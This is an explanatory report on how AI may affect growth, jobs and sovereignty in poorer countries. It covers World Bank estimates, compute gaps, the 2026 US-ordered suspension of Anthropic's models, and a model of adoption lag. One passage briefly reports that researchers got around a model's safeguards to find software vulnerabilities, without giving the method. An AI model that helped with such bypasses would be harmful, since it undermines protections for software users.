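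Chatbots for health workers have had similar difficulties. In a Kenyan trial, a large language model checked health workers' decisions and alerted them to possible mistakes. The workers kept better records and followed guidelines more closely, but patients' clinical outcomes did not significantly improve. In a Nigerian study, a model did not reliably catch missed diagnoses. Health workers found its feedback helpful but were not good at telling its good advice from bad.

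These models depend on what the health worker writes down, so a symptom the nurse does not notice never reaches the model. The World Bank concludes that large language models are not yet a priority for frontline health care. Of 9,762 studies of digital health tools that use AI, only 17 provide causal evidence on how tools for frontline staff affect health, quality of care or efficiency in settings with few resources.

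The Bank is more positive about predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or sorts cases. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped smallholders decide how much to invest in the coming season. Some raised their spending by as much as a third and others saved up to $560, though the typical effect was probably smaller. Kenya's courts use a predictive system to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has made mediation more likely to succeed.

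Predictive tools can fail too. In Bangladesh, a system for identifying poor households from mobile phone data was less accurate than traditional methods, so using it to distribute cash would have excluded more of the people who needed help.

The same type of tool can also be good value in one place and poor value in another. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, where clinics already took chest X-rays, software detected tuberculosis more accurately and more cheaply than human readers. Health camps in Nigeria had to pay for portable X-ray machines as well as software licences. Adding AI to their usual check of symptoms found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

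### Eye screening in India

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age people. Aravind Eye Care System, a hospital network in southern India, has used an algorithm from Google to screen more than 600,000 people for it. Most of the evidence on AI in poorer countries comes from far smaller pilots.

The algorithm only read the photographs. Aravind already had cameras, clinics near patients, staff who could take usable pictures, and hospitals where specialists could treat people whose sight was at risk. Without those hospitals, people could have learned from the screening that they might go blind, but few could have been treated.

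Experience elsewhere shows that AI screening also depends on clinic conditions and follow-up care. In another programme, the AI tool rejected more than a fifth of the eye photographs nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in the images it was trained on. In Rwanda, the World Bank reports, patients who got an immediate result from AI were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral than those who waited for a person to read their images. The faster results helped because follow-up care was available.

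AI also helped clinics in Bangladesh screen 39.5% more patients each day. That is a real gain in productivity, but it doesn't measure how many people kept their sight. If the number of eye surgeons stays the same, faster screening may eventually just lengthen the queue for treatment.

AI can therefore extend a working health system quickly, but building one where none exists still takes years. India also has large hospital networks and many engineers, so Aravind's success is weaker evidence of what AI could soon do in Niger or South Sudan.

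### Gains without catch-up

The World Bank also estimates how much AI could raise potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain when it makes full use of its workers and capital. These are its average annual rates for the 2020s:

| | Without AI's gains | Most optimistic AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Difference | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |

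Developing economies grow faster with AI than without it, but they catch up more slowly. At the rates in the first column, the ratio between the two groups' total output would halve in about 25 years, compared with about 56 years in the AI scenario. Developing countries' lead in growth per person would be smaller still, because their populations grow faster.

The exact rates should not be taken literally, because with only three years of the decade left, raising the advanced economies' average for the decade by 2.4 points would require about eight extra points of growth in each remaining year. But the relative sizes matter, because they follow from assumptions that the Bank's economists also use in their other estimates. They expect AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in poorer ones, and attribute about two-thirds of the difference to slower adoption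 in poorer countries and a third to lower exposure to AI.

The Bank also sees a "high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries". It bases this on gaps in exposure and adoption rather than on a forecast of incomes, and it thinks good policy could change the outcome. Even so, the leading statement of the optimistic view is mainly an argument that poor countries would be better off with AI than without it, and it gives much weaker support to the claim that they will catch up.

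### The other side of low exposure

Low exposure protects jobs, but it also limits the gains. Economists often estimate the effect of a technology on the whole economy by multiplying the productivity gain in each activity by that activity's share of output, and then adding up the results:

total gain ≈ Σ (share of output × productivity gain)

Suppose that generative AI makes every worker in an exposed job 10% more productive, and that all jobs contribute equally to output. Exposed jobs, including those at risk of automation, make up 20.7% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 32.9% in high-income ones, so output would rise by about 2.1% and 3.3% respectively. Poorer countries would therefore gain less from AI even if they adopted it just as fast, although they also have less to fear from it.

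Defenders of the Bank's view can reasonably reply that the formula counts only work that people already do. A country with almost no radiologists has almost no radiology in its GDP, so a tool that reads scans would barely affect the estimate, even if it saved many lives. Exposure figures may therefore understate AI's benefits where expertise is scarcest. But many of those benefits would be better health and schooling, which raise incomes only slowly.

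A more serious limitation is that the 4.5% figure covers generative AI, not AI that can do most human work. The World Bank deliberately avoids predicting when AI might match people at almost any task. In its most advanced scenario, AI spreads to manual work and by 2035 exposes three-quarters of occupations and more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries. Most of the protection that farming and factory work now provide would disappear. The gains could also be much larger, but the field studies provide little evidence about them because they tested tools that helped people who still had jobs.

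### Amodei's hope for much faster growth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considered far more capable systems in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In his "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year. About half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, with AI helping finance ministries and central banks repeat East Asia's success, and the rest from the spread of new technologies that AI had helped invent.

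Amodei wrote that this could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. His estimate is a little optimistic. If income per person grows by 20% a year, it takes about ten years to rise from $2,000 to $13,000. If the 20% is instead growth in the whole economy, and the population grows by 2.5% a year, as it roughly does in the region, it takes about twelve. That would still be much faster than any large region has developed.

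Amodei was more confident that AI could invent new medicines than that it could make poor countries rich, because economies depend on human institutions that intelligence cannot easily change. He worried about corruption, and that some people might reject the technology and fall behind as a result. He presented rapid growth as a goal that people would have to work for rather than the default outcome. He runs a company that sells AI, which is a reason to treat his hopes with some caution, though his essay is frank about the obstacles.

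The half of this view that depends on better decisions seems more doubtful. Many governments already receive competent economic advice and ignore it, often because powerful people profit from bad policies. East Asian countries also grew by selling manufactured goods to richer ones, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect automation to close that route. An AI adviser could recommend South Korea's strategy to Ethiopia, but the strategy depends on foreign customers, which the adviser could not supply.

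The spread of new technologies to poorer countries is more plausible, at least for technologies that need few local institutions. A vaccine that works after one dose and needs no refrigeration could reach a village with a very weak health service, and cheap solar panels could supply electricity where the grid is weak. Robots and factories would be harder to spread because poor countries have little capital to pay for them.

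In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay mainly about the dangers of AI, Amodei again suggested that sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible, but for economies in general rather than for poor countries in particular. Whether poor countries catch up depends mainly on how much faster they grow than rich ones. Income per person is about $75,000 in the United States and $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. If it grew by 20% a year in Africa and 10% in America, Africans would catch up after about 42 years. If it grew by 20% in both, Africans would be as rich as today's Americans within 20 years, but Americans would still be more than 37 times as rich as Africans.

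## The view that dependence on foreign AI is the greater danger

A country can gain income from AI and still lose power over its own affairs. Suppose a tax office uses a foreign model to check returns and collects 10% more revenue. But the foreign company that runs the model now sets the price and decides which requests to refuse and where to store taxpayers' records. Another government can order that company to stop the service. People who worry most about dependence think this loss of control could matter more than the income gap, because a country that relies on others for much of its work may find it hard to refuse their demands.

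For now, the argument fits Germany or Japan better than Niger. Few people in Niger use AI, so few would notice if access were cut off. A poor country that followed the World Bank's advice and adopted AI quickly would have more to lose.

### Access and capacity

The United Nations panel distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to influence how it develops. A country has access if its people can use AI. Capacity also requires computing infrastructure, engineers who can build and adapt models, and officials who understand them well enough to regulate them. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access while "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit".

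Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards that developers built for American users might miss a scam that is written in a local East African language and asks for mobile money. A country with its own testers could find the weakness and adapt a model to fix it, rather than having to hope that the developer will look for it.

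Wealth doesn't guarantee capacity. A rich country can buy the best models and still lack officials who can check them.

### What a supplier controls

A hosted model stops working as soon as the supplier blocks the account, whereas a machine tool keeps working even if its maker falls out with the buyer. The damage depends on how much of the economy relies on the model. If services that could not run without foreign AI made up 20% of GDP and stopped for 18 days, the country would lose about 1% of a year's output. Few economies depend that heavily on a single supplier today, but transformative AI would probably increase their dependence. A supplier or its government might then win concessions just by threatening a cut-off.

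Suppliers can also raise their prices once customers depend on them. Once the bank had replaced clerks costing $500,000 a year with a foreign service costing $300,000, the supplier could raise its price to almost $500,000 before the bank would gain by rehiring clerks, and higher still if new clerks needed training. Competition between suppliers would limit such increases.

A government could recover some of the money by taxing the use of AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill their customers. The country where people use the model would collect the tax, wherever the servers were. A 10% tax on sales of $50 million would raise $5 million. But the proposal would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things, which would reduce the revenue, and suppliers might pass the tax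 on to customers.

Storing data at home doesn't always keep it under local control. The American Cloud Act of 2018 lets law enforcement agencies demand data from American companies wherever the servers are, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). China's National Intelligence Law may also reach data abroad. If a hospital in Nairobi stored its records in Kenya with an American cloud company, American agencies could still demand them with a warrant.

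### Who writes the rules

The United Nations panel, citing the UN's trade and development agency, reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. That is about three-fifths of the UN's membership.

Rules that others write still affect these countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how European regulation spreads abroad, both because companies want to sell in Europe and because other governments copy its laws. Critics of this "Brussels effect" worry that the copied laws will not suit countries with different economies and weaker enforcement.

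The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has different priorities from the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by the severity of the risk. The African strategy sorts risks by kind, and one of its four categories is environmental harm, including electronic waste and the threat that data centres could pose to water supplies. This reflects Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The strategy is not binding, so a foreign company can ignore it.

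Joining the discussions would not give these countries equal influence. The UN scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026, but the London think tank Chatham House says in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that effective global rules are impossible without the United States and its companies. The Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries.

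The EU has influence over AI because companies want to sell to its customers, and the United States because it has jurisdiction over the main developers. A country with neither advantage might still regulate the computers on its own territory, for example by requiring an audit before a developer trains a model there. But that only works if it has computers that developers want to use.

### Compute North and Compute South

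To find out which countries do, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six large cloud providers in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed each provider's cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres where customers can choose to run their work, and recorded which Nvidia AI chips each offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101, in 30 countries, had any of the chips they were looking for. China had 27 of these, the United States 22, and the rest of the world 52.

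They then grouped countries by the best chip available. The A100 (2020) and H100 (2023) were the most useful for training new models, while the V100 (2017) was better suited to running existing ones.

| Group | Number of countries | Best chips in the public cloud | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17 | A100 or H100 | United States, China, India, Ireland |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 | Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan |
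| Compute Desert | All others | None of these | Kenya, Norway, Finland, Niger |

Countries in the Compute North could set conditions on both the training and use of AI models. Those in the Compute South could mainly control which models companies ran locally, and those in the Compute Desert could control neither training nor use through the public cloud. The H100 was available only in eight American regions and one Dutch region.

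American export controls explain why China lacked the H100, but not why most other countries did. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that cloud companies put their best chips near the first large AI developers, most of them American. Developers elsewhere could send training jobs to the United States with little loss of performance, so there was less reason to build locally. A voice assistant responds too slowly if its server is far away, which may be why older chips had spread more widely.

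The labels do not rank national power. The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with very few chips counted as much as one with thousands. It also left out private clusters, government supercomputers and Google's own AI chips. Finland therefore fell into the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 graphics processors. Taiwan was in the Compute South even though it manufactures the leading chips.

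The same researchers later counted AI data centres in 32 countries, with 28 centres in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, as Landymore reports in *AI Is Turbocharging Global Inequality*. More than 150 countries had almost none of the compute needed for training, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. In the 2023 census, the EU's total was 11 and China's was 27, so the method probably changed between the two counts, which makes them a poor measure of growth.

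American companies ran 87 of these centres worldwide. If that figure uses the same definition, at least 61 were outside the United States, and their host countries share control of them with Washington. Countries without centres have to rent access to those abroad. Engineers at Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a model for African languages, work early in the morning because their connection is faster while most American programmers are asleep.

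### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in software. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

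Export controls had mostly applied to chips and other goods. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that the government was also trying to treat some of the models' answers, such as those that might help with a cyberattack, as exports. Under that interpretation, the government could restrict a hosted model even if its weights never left the country.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order did little to stop attackers.

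Most users abroad lost fairly little. They had used Fable 5 for three days, went without it for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's other models. Americans went without Fable 5 for just as long.

The loss was more serious for people who defend computer systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access to Mythos. Chatham House notes that the EU lost this access within days of the offer. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than the company to recover it.

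The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to foreign partners. American defenders therefore had a head start in finding flaws, including in software that other countries use.

Foreign governments also lost confidence that access would last. In a memo days earlier, the White House had insisted that no supplier should be able to cut the US government off from AI it relied on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington had now made Anthropic do that to US allies. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier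 AI and Cybersecurity*.

The episode shows that the United States can withdraw a model worldwide within hours. It is weaker evidence that Washington would do so to extract concessions, because the stated reason was security, American users lost access too, and the government does not appear to have demanded anything from its allies in return.

### After access returned

Fable 5 came back with a new filter that Anthropic had developed with the US government. The filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Users everywhere got this filter, although no other government had helped to decide what it should block.

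Even a country with good testers needs the developer's cooperation to inspect a model. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. But Anthropic declined to give the institute the next version of Mythos to test before the September launch, while granting access to similar American bodies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times.

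The rules for future releases were also unclear. In June, the president had ordered officials to create a voluntary process for developers to submit new models to the US government before release. By mid-October, the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it uncertain whether developers could share their models with foreign governments.

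Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will offer different versions of its AI to different countries, much as it has sometimes sold allies less advanced weapons than it keeps for itself. An American company could weaken a hosted model, monitor its users or withdraw it at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery. The article recommends that Washington set clear rules on which version allies will receive, when the United States can restrict it and how much protection they have against a sudden cut-off.

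Some countries could bargain for such guarantees. The Netherlands has ASML's machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and the Gulf states have energy and money to invest. Most lagging nations have far less to offer or withhold. Washington does have a reason to use restrictions sparingly, because they hurt American companies and push their customers towards competitors.

### From exploitation to exclusion

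Okolo and Raji call dependence on foreign AI a form of technological colonialism, in which companies from rich countries dominate poorer countries' markets at the expense of local ones. Exploitation, however, leaves the weaker side some power, because the stronger side still needs something from it, such as labour, minerals or customers. Workers can strike and governments can raise taxes.

Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, fear that advanced AI could take this power away. If machines did nearly all the work, rich economies might no longer need most people in the Global South as workers or customers. They might want land and minerals but need few local people to extract them. Lechuga López and Lara call this a shift from exploitation to exclusion.

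They expect exclusion to begin before machines can do most physical work. Companies and governments are starting to use AI to decide who gets loans, insurance, contracts and public support. These systems favour people with stable identities, recorded transactions and work that is easy to measure. A street trader who deals in cash can be productive but "economically invisible", because the system cannot check her income or reliability.

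Suppose a bank breaks even if 90% of its borrowers repay. Out of 100 traders with no repayment record, 80 would repay. A loan officer who knew the market might pick out many of those 80. An automated system that could not distinguish between the traders would refuse all 100. None could then build a repayment record, so the system would refuse them again the following year.

Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. At best, everyone gets expert help from AI and location stops mattering. At worst, rich economies bypass most of the Global South. They think the most likely outcome is in between, with informal workers gradually losing access to credit, insurance and supply chains. Wealthy people in poor countries would mostly escape this, so national averages could rise while many citizens became less relevant to the economy.

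The hypothesis is plausible, but they offer no measurements to test it. The system in Bangladesh that used phone data to identify poor households was less accurate than traditional methods, which is an example of the kind of exclusion they describe. AI could also reduce exclusion. A trader who started taking digital payments would create the records that a lender needs, and a model that understood her language might help her apply for a loan.

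The claim that whole populations would become irrelevant depends on much more advanced AI, including cheap and capable robots. Even then, people bypassed by rich economies could keep farming, building and trading with one another, so they would not necessarily be poorer than they are today. The danger is greatest for countries that rely on exports to pay for food, fuel or medicine, because they could lose both income and bargaining power.

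### Building data centres at home

The June withdrawal revived interest in "sovereign AI" in India, Europe and elsewhere, as Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) report in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*. The term usually means AI that runs on computers a country controls within its own borders. A domestic data centre lets the government enforce its own laws on the equipment and keep sensitive data in the country. It may also help the country keep its engineers.

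It is expensive, however. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and 10,000 of them at $30,000 apiece would cost $300 million before the government paid for buildings, cooling or electricity. If the chips lasted four years and were busy 80% of the time, they alone would cost about $1.07 each per hour of use. If they were busy only 20% of the time, that would rise to $4.28. A small country with few AI developers could easily pay several times what renting would cost.

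Ownership matters as much as location. Governments often build "national" compute with the big cloud companies, so an American or Chinese firm may still run the equipment. A state-owned data centre avoids this, but it still needs foreign chips. Another government could block sales of new chips, though it would struggle to take back the ones already installed. Nvidia replaced its flagship chip in 2017, 2020 and 2023, so a country that could not buy the newer chips would soon fall behind.

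Having domestic compute doesn't give a country a good AI model either. If a ministry's data centre has to call Fable 5 on American servers, the United States can still cut off its access. The United Nations panel suggests that developing AI may now require countries to form coalitions and pool their money, energy, data and talent.

### Running open-weight models

Open-weight models are much cheaper to obtain. Once a country has downloaded one, the developer cannot withdraw it, raise its price or read the questions people ask it. A foreign government could still stop some uses, depending on where the model runs.

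| Arrangement | What foreigners could stop at once | What they could stop later |
|---|---|---|
| Private model on its developer's servers | The whole service | Future versions |
| Open-weight model on rented foreign servers | The servers, but the country could move the model elsewhere | New open-weight models |
| Open-weight model on domestically owned servers | Very little | New chips and new open-weight models |

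Governments keep some control over a model even after its weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint.

The developer cannot see or stop misuse of a downloaded model, so the country would have to do its own monitoring, which requires expertise that many lagging nations lack. Developers also often publish the weights without the training data, so local experts can test how the model behaves but cannot fully check what it was trained on.

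Much of the supply of open-weight models comes from China. If America suddenly cut off access to its models, users could turn to Chinese ones that are cheaper and nearly as good, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. Chicago Policy Review warns that Europe would then swap dependence on the United States for a deeper dependence on China. The danger is greater with a service hosted in China than with downloaded weights, which Beijing could not switch off, though users of those weights would still depend on Chinese developers for new models.

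Open models may be only five to seven months behind the leading ones, according to Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute, whom Figueiredo (2026) cites in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. A six-month-old model would usually be good enough for a school or tax office. A security agency might need the newest one, because attackers with better models could use those six months to find flaws that its own model had missed.

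## How late AI reaches poorer economies, and what the delay costs

A new AI model can reach a phone in Malawi on the same day it reaches one in Seattle, but Malawian farms, factories and offices may take many years to use AI as much as American ones do. This delay is called the adoption lag, the number of years by which one country trails another in using a technology productively. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how long the lag will be. If AI makes the leading nations grow much faster, even a lag of a few years could be very expensive for poorer ones.

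### Who uses AI

In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points during 2025 (Microsoft, 2026) and had reached 12.6 points by mid-2026.

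As with incomes, the ratio gives a different picture. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* put the shares at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South in the first quarter, so the ratio stayed at about 1.8 to 1. The South's share rose by 0.8 percentage points from the previous quarter. At that pace, it would reach the North's current level in about four years.

The poorest countries are much further behind. Schellekens reports that two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, but only about 5% do in many low-income ones. *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF staff paper by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), puts AI use at 30% in North America, 9% in sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in South Asia. These figures also come from Microsoft data, so they do not independently confirm Microsoft's results.

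A country can build the best AI models without having the highest rate of AI use. The United States ranks 21st, at 33.0% of working-age people, compared with 64.3% in Singapore and nearly 50% in France.

The measure is crude. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who used AI all day. Microsoft's researchers estimate the number of users from AI activity on computers, the number of computers in the country and the country's ratio of mobile to desktop use, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). Where few people own a computer, the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for mobile phones.

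Limited internet access also holds back the use of AI in poor countries. Even people who can get online by phone often use the internet little, partly because of the price of data, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### From chatbots to production

Economic growth depends more on how many businesses use AI in production. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, studied which occupations benefit from AI. They used five samples, each of about a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from January 2025 to February 2026. They matched each conversation to an occupation, estimated how much time it saved and valued that time at local wages.

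They then calculated an index of how concentrated the benefits are in better-paid occupations. It is zero if each occupation's share of the benefits matches its share of jobs, and close to one if a few highly paid workers get nearly everything. The index was 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania. A country would score 0.98 if all the benefits went to the best-paid 2% of its workers. Professionals make up less than 5% of Tanzania's workforce, so most farmers, traders and labourers there probably gain almost nothing directly from Claude.

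The data cover only one company's chatbot, Claude, which has attracted many programmers. They leave out China and businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Including those businesses would probably make the benefits look even more concentrated, since about half of their traffic is computing work. But AI is starting to spread to more occupations. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months.

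Less experienced workers tend to gain most when researchers give everyone AI and train them to use it, as the economist Alex Imas notes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*. But when people choose for themselves whether to use it, the main users are skilled, well-paid workers in rich countries. This difference helps to explain why the trials in schools and clinics can look more encouraging than national statistics.

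### How automation speeds up growth

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, estimated the cost of a lag in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder. The accompanying technical note, by Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Either a person or a machine does each one:

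Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. Machines and workers are each spread evenly over their own tasks, so each machine task gets K/f machines and each human task gets L/(1−f) workers. Doing a lot of one task cannot make up for skipping another.

Doubling the number of machines raises output by 32% if machines do 40% of the tasks, and by 87% if they do 90%. The tasks still done by people limit how much extra machines can add, and this limit weakens as machines take on a larger share of tasks. Once machines do everything, they can keep building more machines, and the economy grows at a rate that depends on how much of its output it reinvests.

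Latham-Proença's figure of 18% annual growth under full automation comes from a 2024 scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their scenario, each dollar's worth of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, and the economy invests 56% of its output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18. No large economy invests that much today. Latham-Proença describes the 18% as a published benchmark, not a forecast.

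He assumes that f rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once only the hardest tasks remain. In his central scenario, the leading economies, in which he includes China, take 15 years to automate fully, and their annual growth rises from 2% to 18%. Poorer economies follow the same curve after an adoption lag of D years.

### Why poorer countries automate later

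Latham-Proença gives four reasons for the lag. AI is better at mental tasks than physical ones, so it can automate banking, law and software before mining or farming. The United States therefore has more work that AI can take over early than Mali does. (This reason does not fit neatly into his formula for the lag, so he leaves it out.)

Machines are expensive, and businesses in poor countries have less money to buy them and pay higher interest when they borrow. One person in Benin uses ChatGPT all the time for advice on crypto trading, but a company that ran AI on every transaction would face a much larger bill.

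To work well, AI also needs things such as reliable power, good data and managers who can reorganise a business around it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists the lack of these among the main obstacles. China already makes cars with many robots, so a better robot can slot into an existing production line, whereas Zambia would have to build the car factory first.

The remaining reason for the delay is low wages. Suppose a robot can do one worker's job for $50,000 a year, including the cost of buying and maintaining it. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000 by automating. In Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. A business in Lilongwe could therefore be right not to buy the robot, even if it knew about the technology and had the money.

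Comparing wages alone exaggerates the difference, because workers in poor countries often produce less per year, partly because they have worse tools. If it took three workers in Lilongwe to do the work of one in Seattle, the robot would save $6,000 in wages in Lilongwe. The Seattle employer would then save about 11 times as much in wages per robot, instead of more than 30 times.

### Turning a cost disadvantage into years

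If machines keep getting cheaper, automation will eventually pay in Lilongwe too. Latham-Proença's formula for the delay is:

D = h × log₂(R)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. R is the poorer country's cost disadvantage, which is the ratio of machine costs to labour costs there divided by the same ratio in the leading country. Suppose R is 10 and machine costs halve every three years. They will fall to an eighth of their starting level after nine years and a tenth after about ten, so a task that American firms automate in 2030 would be worth automating in the poorer country in about 2040.

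| Cost disadvantage | Machine costs halve every 1.5 years | Every 3 years | Every 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 30 times | 7 years | 15 years | 29 years |

Latham-Proença's central estimate of the lag is ten years. The formula gives only weak support for this, because nobody has measured the cost disadvantage. He calculates that if costs halved every three years, a ten-year lag would imply a roughly tenfold cost disadvantage.

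### Why the gap grows

Being ten years behind matters fairly little when growth is slow, but much more when it is fast. If two countries both grow by 2% a year, the one ten years behind is 18% poorer. If both grow by 18% a year, it is 81% poorer. Latham-Proença compares this to two cyclists 30 seconds apart on a flat road. When the leader starts downhill, the distance between them grows, though they are still 30 seconds apart.

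To isolate the effect of the delay, he compares two possible futures for the same poorer countries. In one, AI raises their growth as soon as it raises growth in the leading economies. In the other, they get the same boost D years later:

growth without the lag = g + b(t)

growth with the lag = g + b(t − D)

Here g is the countries' ordinary growth rate and b(t) is the extra growth from AI in year t. Subtracting one from the other removes g, so each year the gap grows by b(t) − b(t − D). When these differences are added up over time, most of the boosts cancel, because the delayed countries eventually receive them too. They are still missing only the last D years' worth:

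ln(income without the lag ÷ income with it) = the sum of b over the last D years

Natural logarithms turn compound growth into amounts that can be added. In the central scenario, the full boost raises annual growth from 2% to 18%, or by 16 percentage points. By year 25, the delayed countries have missed ten years of this boost, which lowers the logarithm of their income by 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. Since e^1.6 is about 4.95, their income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

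The technical note's formulas also show how the gap develops:

| Years since automation took off | Extra growth without the lag | Extra growth with the lag | Income without the lag ÷ income with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10.2 points | 0 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 16 points | 2.4 points | 2.7 |
| 20 | 16 points | 10.2 points | 4.4 |
| 25 | 16 points | 16 points | 5.0 |

After five years, the loss would be hard to detect in ordinary economic statistics. Most of the gap opens between years 10 and 20, when the leaders are growing very fast and the others are still waiting or just starting.

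In the model, the delayed countries still become much richer. Their average income rises from $4,200 per person to about $22,000 after 25 years, compared with about $7,800 if AI had no effect on growth and about $108,000 if there were no lag.

The ratio of rich to poor countries' incomes would still grow by a factor of about 4.4. This is slightly less than 5 because Latham-Proença assumes that ordinary growth is 2.5% a year in poorer countries and 2% in leading ones. The ratio of British to Malian incomes took two centuries to grow fivefold, while a similar change would take 25 years in this scenario.

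### The price of each year

Latham-Proença's estimates cover 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. He puts the total income lost to the lag at about $1.25 quadrillion in present value, discounting future income by 4% a year. The world economy currently produces about $110 trillion a year. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of that.

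Coefficient Giving also converts income into welfare, valuing a 1% rise equally whether a person is rich or poor. By its usual method, shortening the lag by a year would do as much good as saving about 115 million lives. The conversion depends on moral judgements about how to weigh income against lives, and Latham-Proença lets readers change it in an online calculator.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the loss of welfare over 25 years.

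| Assumption | Loss compared with the central scenario | Eventual income without the lag ÷ income with it |
|---|---|---|
| Central scenario | 100% | 5.0 |
| Lag of 5 years | 60% | 2.2 |
| Lag of 20 years | 123% | 24.5 |
| Machines take over only half of the remaining human tasks | 37% | 1.8 |
| Growth of 10% under full automation | 52% | 2.2 |
| Growth of 30% under full automation | 170% | 16.4 |
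| Transition of 30 years | 40% | 5.0 |
| Transition of 5 years | 147% | 5.0 |

Shortening the lag from ten years to five removes 40% of the loss, and eliminating the last five years removes the other 60%. Cutting a year from the lag therefore reduces the loss by more when the lag is already short.

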